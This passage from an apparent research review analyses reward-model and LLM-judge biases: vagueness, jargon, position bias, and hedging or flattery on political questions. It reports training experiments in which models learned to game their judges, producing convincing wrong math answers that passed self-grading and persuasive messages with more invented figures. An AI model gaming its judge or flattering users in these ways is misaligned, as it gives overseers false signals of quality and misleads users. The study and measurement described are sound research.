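A vague answer avoids error by saying little that could be wrong. It expresses no doubt, and some judges prefer it to a specific answer. The main evidence is the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which measured the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

To isolate each feature, the researchers used the same double rewriting as in the padding test. For vagueness, GPT-4o's first rewrite touched on many aspects of the topic without detail, and its second explained the most relevant aspect in depth at roughly the same length. The 100 questions were mostly about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific. Because the questions required expertise, the researchers judged these pairs themselves. This is a weakness, since they knew what the study was about. Paid participants judged the pairs for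 the other four features.

Across all five features, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness, the models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. They chose the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models and people mostly agreed on list formatting, and both favored lists.

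The vague answer in the published example lists short headings, such as data, applications and challenges, with little under each. In the formatting test, the reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for structure.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the biases partly to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

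One proposed explanation for why vague answers win is that annotators penalise broad statements less because they are harder to falsify. Suppose a specific claim earns 0.5 points if it looks right and loses 1.5 if the judge spots an error, while a vague claim always earns 0.2. If the judge spots every error, a player whose specific claims are right 80% of the time expects only 0.1 points from being specific, so it should be vague. If the judge spots no errors, a specific claim always earns 0.5, so the player should be specific even when it is guessing. For this player, vagueness is the better strategy once the judge spots more than 75% of errors. A player that is right 95% of the time should be specific however many errors the judge spots.

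On this account, vague answers should appeal most to judges that check claims carefully. But the human experts preferred the specific answers, and the reward models, which are probably worse at checking, scored the vague ones higher. Perhaps these models score broad answers as if they were complete.

To reduce this bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and kept the original preference. Training the reward model further on 1,000 such pairs reduced its disagreement with people on vagueness by about 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 36). They also trained a version on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. It chose the vague answer 38.5% of the time, the longer one 45.2% instead of 60.1%, and the one with jargon about 23%. Accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by only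 about 0.9%. Separate training against sycophancy didn't help: disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, although a change that small could be chance.

A reward model gives the same two answers the same scores every time, so the 61% is the share of questions on which the vague answer wins. If it were instead the chance of a vague answer winning on each question, the fix would move the equilibrium from always vague to always specific. But vague answers still win on more than a third of questions after the fix, and a player that learns which ones can stay vague there. The counterexamples also cover only the kind of vagueness that GPT-4o produced on request, and Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a model against the corrected judges to see whether it would produce another kind.

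### Two camps and a middle answer

On a divisive question, a player may take a middle position because it doesn't know which side the judge is on. Suppose users split evenly into two camps. Each camp values its own side's answer at 2 and the other side's at 0, and both value a middle answer at m. The judge is a randomly drawn user who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how the middle answer does against either partisan answer.

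| Value of the middle answer to both camps | Win rate among supporters of the partisan answer | Win rate among opponents | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 62% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 82% | 60% |

At 1.5, the middle answer beats both partisan answers, so it is the Condorcet winner, and both players give it every time.

The middle answer trails by 2 − m in one camp and leads by m in the other. Because the logistic curve is symmetric, the middle answer wins overall if its lead is larger than its deficit, which happens when m is above 1. Under this midpoint condition, the middle answer has to be worth more to each camp than the average of the two partisan answers. With equal camps, a middle answer that wins also gives users more value on average than either partisan answer.

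At 0.5, the middle answer loses to both partisan answers, which tie with each other. So any mixture of the two partisan answers is an equilibrium, including always giving the same one. A KL penalty selects the one mixture that keeps the two answers in the same ratio as in the reference policy. If the reference policy gave them equally often, each user has a 50% chance of getting the opposing side's answer.

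The partisan mixture is also fragile. If one camp grows to 51% of users, its answer beats the other camp's answer 50.8% of the time and, without a KL penalty, displaces it completely. A middle answer worth 1.5 remains the equilibrium until one camp reaches about 72% of users.

Election theory has a similar result. In the classic Hotelling–Downs model, everyone votes for the nearer of two candidates, and both candidates move to the median voter's position. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model* (Wolf and Meir, 2026) shows that this can change when people are free to stay at home. In the version closest to the preference game, candidates maximise their margin of victory, and voters lose interest when even the nearer candidate is far away. If voting costs are spread evenly, neither candidate gains by moving slightly away from the median when voters cluster in the centre, but a candidate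 can gain by doing so when voters cluster towards the extremes.

A judge that scores answers one at a time may favour a middle answer even when it would lose a direct comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley-Terry model trained on many people's pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, an answer's average win rate against the alternatives in the data.

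Suppose the middle answer is worth 0.8 to both camps and wins only 46% of its comparisons with either partisan answer. If the data also contain ten poor answers worth −1 to everyone, the middle answer's average win rate against all other answers is 79.2%, compared with 78.8% for each partisan answer, so the scoring judge ranks it first. This happens because the middle answer reliably beats the poor ones in both camps, while a partisan answer beats them less often in the opposing camp.

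### What the player knows about the user

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about grants for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention grants less often. The reward model can't learn that the right answer depends on income, because its input doesn't include the user's income.

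In the two-camp game, the player hedges in equilibrium when the user's political views are hidden. With the same objective, it flatters instead if the prompt reveals the user's camp and the user who wrote it also judges the answers. The answer from the user's own side, worth 2, then beats a middle answer worth 1.5 in 62% of comparisons and the opposing answer in 88%.

A player with only a clue to the user's camp should hedge until it is about 72% sure, and flatter above that. If the middle answer is worth 1.9, the threshold rises to about 94%. A better middle answer therefore makes flattery less attractive, but a player who is certain of the user's camp still has an incentive to flatter.

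The behaviour of trained models broadly fits this pattern. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a tuned model responded to all 84 open-ended political prompts with a balanced range of perspectives. Tests that force a model to agree or disagree with a statement rule out this response. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models take sides on 48 Swiss referendums, and most of them sided most often with parties near the centre. This evidence is weaker because the referendum results may have been in the models' training data, and GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote in 97.9% of cases.

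In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions on ten divisive topics, sometimes including a short biography of the user. Every model with enough usable answers moved towards liberal positions for a user described as liberal and towards conservative ones for a user described as conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. The threshold would predict this, since those demographic traits seldom reveal someone's politics with much certainty.

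Vocabulary is another clue. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same questions with terms associated with opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The experiment doesn't show that preference training caused these shifts, because models may also have learned from ordinary text that certain words go with certain opinions.

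In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models inferred participants' political views from their past conversations, and participants tended to rate the guesses as somewhat or very accurate. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may therefore pass the threshold even if the user never states their politics.

### When a balanced answer is the right one

The largest test of balanced answers is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Some answers argued for one side, some were models' default answers, and the balanced ones gave each side a short paragraph and then acknowledged the trade-offs. Balanced answers most often came closest to the highest approval that both sides could share equally. On average, the two sides' approval of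 them differed by less than 5%, and their approval was less than 10% below that of answers that took the participant's own side.

If approval is a fair measure of value, the midpoint condition holds whenever the gap in approval between own-side and opposing answers is more than twice the approval lost by giving a balanced answer instead of an own-side one. That seems likely on issues as divisive as these. However, each participant saw only one answer per issue, so the study didn't measure how often a balanced answer would win a direct comparison. Because balanced answers lose a little approval, a player who knows the user's side can still gain a little by taking it.

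Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, and avoided factual ones, such as whether climate change is happening. A balanced answer can help people on both sides of a values question understand the disagreement, but it misleads when the question is factual and settled. If two camps disagree about a fact, a middle answer that calls the evidence mixed could be worth 1.5 to both and win 60% of its comparisons while being false. The midpoint condition depends only on what users like, so it applies equally to both kinds of question.

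A balanced answer is also wrong when the user has asked for one side's best argument. On a factual question, balance is right when the evidence is divided. On questions of values, a developer can test why a model gives balanced answers by adding the user's political views to the prompt. Adding them usually doesn't make a balanced answer wrong, so a model that switches to the user's side was probably balanced only because it didn't know which side the user was on.

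## Can a player make use of position bias?

Position bias is among the best-documented faults of model judges, and it can determine a large share of their verdicts. A player gains from it only if its choices affect where its answer appears or how well the answer does in each position. In most training set-ups they don't, so the bias mainly weakens the signal that players learn from.

### How random order cancels the bias

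Suppose a judge that ignored order would prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and that coming first adds a fixed amount d to an answer's chance of winning. A then wins with probability P + d when it comes first. When B comes first, B wins with probability 1 − P + d, which leaves A with P − d. If the order is random, A's overall chance is

½(P + d) + ½(P − d) = P

and the bias cancels exactly. With P at 0.601, as for the padded answer about exercise, and d at 0.2, padding wins 80.1% of the time in the first slot, 40.1% in the second and 60.1% overall. Best responses and equilibria are the same as with an unbiased judge.

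A fixed d can't apply to every pair, because no probability can exceed 1. Adding the slot bonus, b, to the score inside the logistic function is more realistic. An answer that leads by 0.4 then wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(0.4 + b)) in the first slot and 1 / (1 + e^−(0.4 − b)) in the second. The table applies this to the padding game. The last column gives the equilibrium share of padded answers when tau is 0.1 and the reference policy pads 20% of the time.

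| Slot bonus | Padded answer first | Padded answer second | Average | Equilibrium padding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 40% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 35.4% | 57.8% | 35% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 16.8% | 54.2% | 28% |
| 4.7 | 99.4% | 1.3% | 50.4% | 21% |

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any finite slot bonus moves an answer's average win rate across the two slots towards 50% but never past it. Two answers with equal scores average exactly 50%, and a higher score raises an answer's win rate in both slots, so the higher-scoring answer stays above 50%. The top-scoring answer is therefore still the Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty the equilibrium doesn't change. With a penalty, the weaker signal leaves the policy nearer the reference policy, as random verdict flips do. At a tau of 0.01 and a slot bonus of 2, however, the model still pads 95% of its answers.

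Unlike random flips, a slot bonus removes a larger share of the winning margin when the lead is small. A bonus of 2 removes 57% of the margin from a lead of 0.4, but only 20% from a lead of 3. This can change the result when a player can't choose its policy freely. In the earlier example from Munos and colleagues, the middle answer has a 50.5% win rate against the mixture of best and worst answers. A slot bonus of 2, averaged over both orders, lowers that to 49.2%, so the mixture becomes the better choice.

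### How often order decides the verdict

A judge that ignores order should pick the same answer when the two swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,120 pairs with three small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Some of this inconsistency comes from random variation between calls rather than position bias.

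They then gave 13 judges 650 questions with six answers each. When six models of different ability had written the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3%. When a single model had written all six, the figures rose to 25.0% and 43.6%. Self-play resembles the second case because the competing answers come from the same model or closely related ones. Order therefore matters more in training than a test on very different answers would suggest.

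In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. They used human ratings to measure how far apart the two texts in each pair were. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same school text in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Brocai and Becker argue that an inconsistent verdict on a close pair amounts to a tie.

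Such ties can look like circular preferences. A judge may be undecided between A and B, and between B and C, yet consistently prefer A to C. More inconsistent judges tended to have a larger share of contradictory triples (a correlation of 0.93), but almost all of these triples involved ties, and the rate of strict circles was 0.0% for every judge. Position bias can produce a false circle if the judge sees each pair in only one order. A judge that always picks the first answer, and sees A before B, B before C and C before A, appears to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

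A very biased judge can still rank answers usefully. Gemma-3-4B picked the same school text in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its overall ranking agreed with the human one almost as well (a correlation of 0.68, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano). Both models' rankings combined many comparisons in both orders.

The direction of the bias depends on the task as well as the judge. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on school texts but only 3% of the time on essays. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected verdicts on about 27,700 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5.1 picked the second answer 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. But Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated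 that GPT-5.1 gave the first slot a bonus of 0.95 when it compared sets of factual statements. Their estimates for 15 judges ranged from a bonus of 2.40 for the second slot to 1.74 for the first. Claude Opus 4.8 had almost no preference for elaborate answers but gave the first slot a bonus of 1.36, though that estimate rests on a single set of 30 answers.

Measurements of position bias can transfer poorly from one task to another. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared news summaries in *BayesJudge*, it strongly preferred the second slot, with a bonus of 4.7 on the scale of the table above, compared with 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini. On the factual statements, Xu, Zeng and colleagues measured a bonus of only 0.05 for Claude Haiku, in favour of the first slot.

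Order can affect a judge's choices even when it picks the first and second options equally often, because it can favour different slots on different pairs. In *PerSo* (2026), which tested models on real-world persuasion, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) swapped the order of each pair and found that order decided a median of 40% of the items in a run, ranging from 8% to 84%. The share was about the same whether or not the judge was assessing its own model's text, so a model that judges itself in self-play wouldn't necessarily gain from the bias.

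### Human judges

People seem to have a weaker position bias. Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, perhaps partly because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Cai, Fan and colleagues used, people chose answer A 2,771 times and answer B 2,659 times, a difference that chance could explain. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and both the people and the model judge were consistent more than 90% of the time on average.

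An even split can hide opposite biases among human judges too, and they also find close pairs harder. Those recruited by Feng and colleagues were inconsistent on 14.5% of pairs when different models had written the answers and 33.2% when one model had written them all. But different people judged the two orders, so these figures combine position bias with ordinary disagreement between judges.

### When position becomes strategic

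The simplest case in which position bias doesn't cancel is a training pipeline with a fixed order. Suppose a model's answer always comes before a fixed reference answer, and the judge adds 2 to the first answer's score. An answer exactly as good as the reference then wins 88% of the time. The bonus doesn't change which of the model's answers is best, because they all get it, but the win rate greatly exaggerates their quality. The bonus also weakens the training signal, since a lead of 0.4 over the reference raises the win rate by only 3.6 points, compared with 9.9 without the bonus.

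A player can exploit a fixed order if an answer's position correlates with its content in the data. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a model's labels agreed with human choices 63.0% of the time when the answer that people preferred came first, and 69.3% when it came second. If a dataset always puts a plain answer first and a padded one second, and a judge that otherwise scores them equally adds 0.5 to the second, the padded answers win 62% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels without information about the order learns to score padded answers 0.5 higher. The position bias has then become a length bias, which a player can exploit even if all later comparisons use random order.

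Another exception is an answer whose content works better in one slot than the other. For example, an answer that criticises "the other response" might be more persuasive after the judge has read that response. Suppose this answer leads a plain one by 1 when it comes second, winning 73.1% of the time, and trails by 0.2 when it comes first, winning 45.0%. It then wins 59.1% of the time on average, so both players would use the criticism at equilibrium. Random order cancels only the part of a slot effect that all answers share. This example is a deduction from the model, not an observed behaviour, but GPT-5.4-mini's opposite biases on school texts and essays show that slot effects can depend on what the judge is reading.

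Finally, some players can influence their position directly. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI assistants choose between offers from businesses. The first offer to arrive had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it. A business could therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving its offer. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), AI agents picked tools from a directory. When the descriptions were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 points higher, although Claude favoured the second.

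When speed determines the order, the position bonus works like the padding bonus. Suppose coming first adds 2 to an offer's score and rushing lowers its quality by 0.5. A rushed offer then beats a careful one 82% of the time. Both players therefore rush at equilibrium, and the customer gets a worse offer. Language models in preference training usually can't influence the order, because the developer's software arranges the answers after the models have written them.

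### What the corrections cost and leave behind

Randomising the order needs no extra calls to the judge and gives the same expected payoff as averaging both orders, but each verdict is noisier. Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. In the example with a lead of 0.4 and a slot bonus of 2, averaging one verdict from each order gives less than half the variance of averaging two verdicts in random order. A developer with a fixed budget has to weigh this lower variance against using the second call to compare new answers.

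The result also depends on how inconsistent verdicts are counted. Counting each as half a win for both answers gives the ordinary average, 54.2% in the example. If the two verdicts are independent, the padded answer wins both with probability 0.917 × 0.168, or 0.154, and loses both with probability 0.083 × 0.832, or 0.069. Discarding inconsistent verdicts therefore gives it 69% of the remaining pairs, more than the 59.9% it would win with no position bias. Discarding removes the slot bonus but exaggerates the judge's other preferences, including its preference for padding. It also removes 78% of the pairs in this example, and pairs with close answers are the most likely to be removed.

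If the judge reports probabilities, a developer can remove the slot bonus by averaging the log-odds from the two orders. The win rates of 91.7% and 16.8% have log-odds of 2.4 and −1.6, which average to 0.4, the original lead. If the judge reports only wins and losses, a statistical model can estimate the slot bonus from many comparisons. Cai, Fan and colleagues show that the estimate doesn't require both orders for every pair. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time from the first slot, scores alone can't explain the cycle, so the model attributes it to a slot bonus, even if the judge's preferences really are circular.

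These corrections usually assume that each judge has a single slot bonus. When Cai, Fan and colleagues varied the bonus between pairs in a simulation, the correlation between their estimated ranking and the true one fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. Their method also remained stable on real data when the judges saw almost every pair in only one order, while a method that ignored order did much worse. But a bonus estimated on one task may be wrong on another, as the results for Claude Haiku show.

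Removing position bias does not correct the judge's taste in content. In the padding game, removing a slot bonus of 2 restores the full signal and raises the equilibrium padding share from 28% to 40%. Xu, Zeng and colleagues asked judges to find the best five of 30 answers. Judges that favoured elaborate wording found 61% of the best answers with or without a majority vote over both orders. They also prove that ordinary comparisons can reveal a slot bonus but not a length bonus. The same answer can appear in either slot but has only one length, so the comparisons can't separate its quality from the judge's liking for its length.

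Scoring answers one at a time removes the effect of answer order, but the order in which the grades are listed can still bias the score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models choose a grade from a list of descriptions. Some models favoured grades near the top of the list and others favoured those near the bottom. Reordering the list changed which answer ranked first on 15 to 41% of prompts. Averaging scores over random orders improved agreement with people mainly for the most biased models. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten.

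Developers can also train the judge to resist position bias. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge both for correct verdicts and for giving the same verdict in either order. This moves the extra work from each comparison to the judge's training. The reward for correctness is essential, because a judge that always picks the longer answer also gives the same verdict in either order.

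## What happens when models are trained against a judge for several rounds?

According to *RSPO* (2025), most self-play methods for language models search for the Nash equilibrium of a given preference model. If an exploit belongs to that equilibrium, it should recur across runs, persist as training continues, disappear under an unbiased judge and beat the plain answer. Three training experiments each test part of this prediction: one on wrong answers that look right, one on messages that compete for an audience, and one on judges with planted biases.

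### A model that grades its own mathematics

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou used one model, Qwen3-4B, to answer grade-school math problems and judge the answers. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and accepted those that scored at least 0.5. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

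The model had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20%. With reasoning, it solves most of these problems, leaving few wrong answers for a judge to accept. The restriction was meant to make an easy test resemble tasks that models mostly get wrong.

Zhou also compared every final answer with the correct number, keeping this check hidden from the judge and out of training so the model couldn't learn to satisfy it. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 on average over three runs, while the share of correct answers went from 0.209 to 0.202. The exploit recurred and persisted with this model when Zhou extended the training to five iterations, again with three runs. The pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy hardly moved.

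A rising pass rate could mean that the judge had become more lenient, since the model being trained was also the judge. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge wrong answers from before and after training, using a smaller set of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the errors had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly laid out and contained faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those that passed before, so a preference for length can't explain their success.

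### How far the pass rate can rise above accuracy

The judge's pass rate combines its treatment of right and wrong answers:

pass rate = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Before training, accuracy was 0.209. The judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, so the pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, already 0.507 above accuracy. Because the pass rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, which was 0.791 here. After training, the gap reached 0.735.

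When Zhou allowed reasoning on a harder variant of the problems, accuracy was 83.6%, the limit was 0.164 and the gap was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct. An exploit of this kind therefore needs a model that is often wrong. The limit doesn't determine how close a particular judge will come to it. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as both policy and judge, accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and its pass rate rose less. But Qwen3-8B also started out fairly strict, accepting 44% of wrong answers, and ended up accepting 93%.

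Zhou also ran a control that differed only in using the hidden check to supply the reward. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. Training on the judge's verdicts had raised the pass rate by 0.14 with no gain in accuracy. So the exploit came from the judge, not from DPO or the data.

### Other judges and panels of judges

A model could learn quirks that only its own judge has. To test this, Zhou had other models judge the same answers. The table shows results for the run with the mildest exploit.

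| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more errors after training, although the effect was weakest for Llama. The panel hardly improved on its strictest member, which accepted 56.8% of wrong answers. If the three judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted 47% of wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). All three actually accepted 55%, because they tended to accept the same errors.

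Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in this training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. Zhou attributes this to all these judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. If so, any rule under which an additional vote in favour can only help an answer will pass errors that look plausible enough. In the game, a panel is one more judge with its own preferences, and it helps only to the extent that its members reject different mistakes.

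### Runs that missed the exploit

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, and only three of five runs developed the exploit. In those three, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no real change in accuracy, and the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 54% to 75–82%. In the other two, the pass rate fell by 5.5 and 1.2 points.

The pass rate rose far more than it fell, so this looks less like random drift than an exploit that some runs never found, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. But the Gemma runs were short, and nobody knows whether the other two would have done the same with more training.

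Answers got longer in the three exploited Gemma runs, whereas they got shorter in the Qwen runs. The share of Gemma answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%. The same reward for looking right can evidently produce short errors in one model and long ones in another, so a developer who watches only answer length could miss the problem.

### From accepted answers to winning answers

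Zhou's judge accepts or rejects one answer at a time, so this isn't yet a pairwise preference game. A simple rule turns it into one. Let an accepted answer beat a rejected one, and split the win evenly when both get the same verdict. If the judge accepts the first answer with probability a and the second with probability b, independently, the first wins with probability

a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b)

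The best response to any opponent is the answer the judge accepts most often, just as the best response under a Bradley-Terry judge is the top-scoring answer. With the pass rates above, the trained policy beats the original 61% of the time.

In the run shown in the table, the judge accepted 96.5% of correct answers and 90.6% of wrong ones after training. By the formula, a correct answer would still beat a wrong one 53% of the time, down from 66% before training. The judge therefore still preferred correct answers on average, but convincing errors were the best this model could find when it wasn't allowed to reason. Even the control that rewarded correct answers barely raised its accuracy. A player free to give any answer might do slightly better by being right, but the lead is small and the comparison is rough, because the correct answers probably came mostly from easier problems.

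A judge that sees both answers side by side might also behave differently from one that sees them separately, since two different results can't both be right. The evidence is mixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw one solution at a time, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In a preliminary run in which the judge compared two solutions, the model exploited the judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

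*JarvisEvo* (2025) reports the opposite for a photo-editing model that evaluates its own edits. Rewarding an edit for its win rate against other attempts led to less exploitation than rewarding its absolute score. The theory gives no reason to expect one result over the other, because a bonus that raises an answer's score also raises its win rate. Switching to comparisons therefore helps only if it changes what the judge detects.

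### A judge that has to answer first

Zhou instructed the judge to recompute the solution and to reject the answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer first and accept the proposed answer only if the two matched. The judge could still see the proposed answer, but it now accepted only 1.2% of the wrong ones. Its own answers were correct 97% of the time, so it had been able to solve the problems before but had been swayed by the proposed answers.

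A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The recomputing judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times that limit, so its supposedly independent solutions must have depended on the answer it was judging. In the pairwise game, having the judge commit to its own answer first raises a correct answer's win rate against a wrong one from 53% to about 98%.

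Zhou also trained the model on the verdicts of a stricter judge, which solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy again stayed roughly flat, so removing the reward for convincing errors didn't by itself teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

The method stops working when the judge can't do the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge choose among 16 programs, without further training. Zhou measured the gap between the share of problems on which the judge accepted its chosen program and the share on which that program passed the tests. With committing first, the gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B but grew from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The larger Qwen3-14B had a gap of 0.225, hardly better than the 8B model's,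 so much of the problem remained even with capable judges.

The method also needs a final answer that the judge can match exactly. Advice and essays have no such answer, and flattery and padding matter most on those tasks, so they need other changes to the judging. Finally, the protection weakens if the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes, which is a real possibility when one model is both judge and policy.

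### Messages that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) uses a contest closer to the pairwise preference game. A model wrote two messages about the same product, election candidate or news story, with instructions to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people with short biographies, each of whom chose one message. The model trained on the message that most of them chose, and in a second version of the method it also learned to predict their comments.

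The table shows results for the second version. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked for misleading messages. It flagged sales pitches that might count as unfair or deceptive trade practices, and figures in campaign statements and social media posts that didn't appear in the source.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
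| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language in campaign statements also became more common. It rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

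The absolute increases are less dramatic than the relative ones. Misleading sales pitches from Qwen rose by 40%, or about four more in every thousand. Invented figures in its social media posts rose by 189%, to just under 5% of posts. The check for disinformation was also crude. It looked only for numbers, so it would flag a harmless figure and miss a false claim made in words. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different versions of the training. In the version that gained 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

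The extra false claims are too rare to explain most of the gains. The share of Llama's sales pitches that GPT-4o flagged rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if every one of those extra pitches had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.32 points of the 5.9-point gain in win rate. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives at most 3.1 points out of 7.5. The rest must have come from other changes, perhaps livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. Showing that a false claim is itself an exploit would require comparing the same message with and without it.

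People also preferred the trained model's writing. In a test of Llama's sales pitches, participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated customers. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people judging 49 products, so the margin of error is wider than their calculation implies. The result supports the gain in win rate, but it doesn't show that people reward deception, because the test didn't separate pitches that contained false claims from the others.

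When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of by biography, the average gains in win rate were larger on all three tasks. The side effects were weaker and more mixed. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, invented figures in campaign statements didn't increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts fell by 5.7%. Inventing figures therefore doesn't seem necessary for winning votes in this game. Populist language increased with both audiences, both models and both versions of the training, which makes it the best candidate here for an equilibrium strategy. Whether it is also an exploit depends on the designer's standard, since El and Zou count it as harmful but some voters may want it.

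Each model made only one pass through its training data, against messages from the original model, which is roughly one step towards a best response. If every campaign trained its model in the same way, each would be back at 50%, and voters would see more populist statements. The experiment can't show whether a second round would make the statements even more populist. El and Zou repeated the flagging three times for each model, but the repeats measure variation in GPT-4o's verdicts, not between training runs.

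### Judges with planted biases

Zhou had to work out afterwards what the judge was rewarding, and so did El and Zou. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, chose the bias themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, either to follow instructions or to answer health questions. One judge scored the quality of each answer from 0 to 1, and a second judge looked for a single feature:

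reward = quality score + 0.5 if the feature is present

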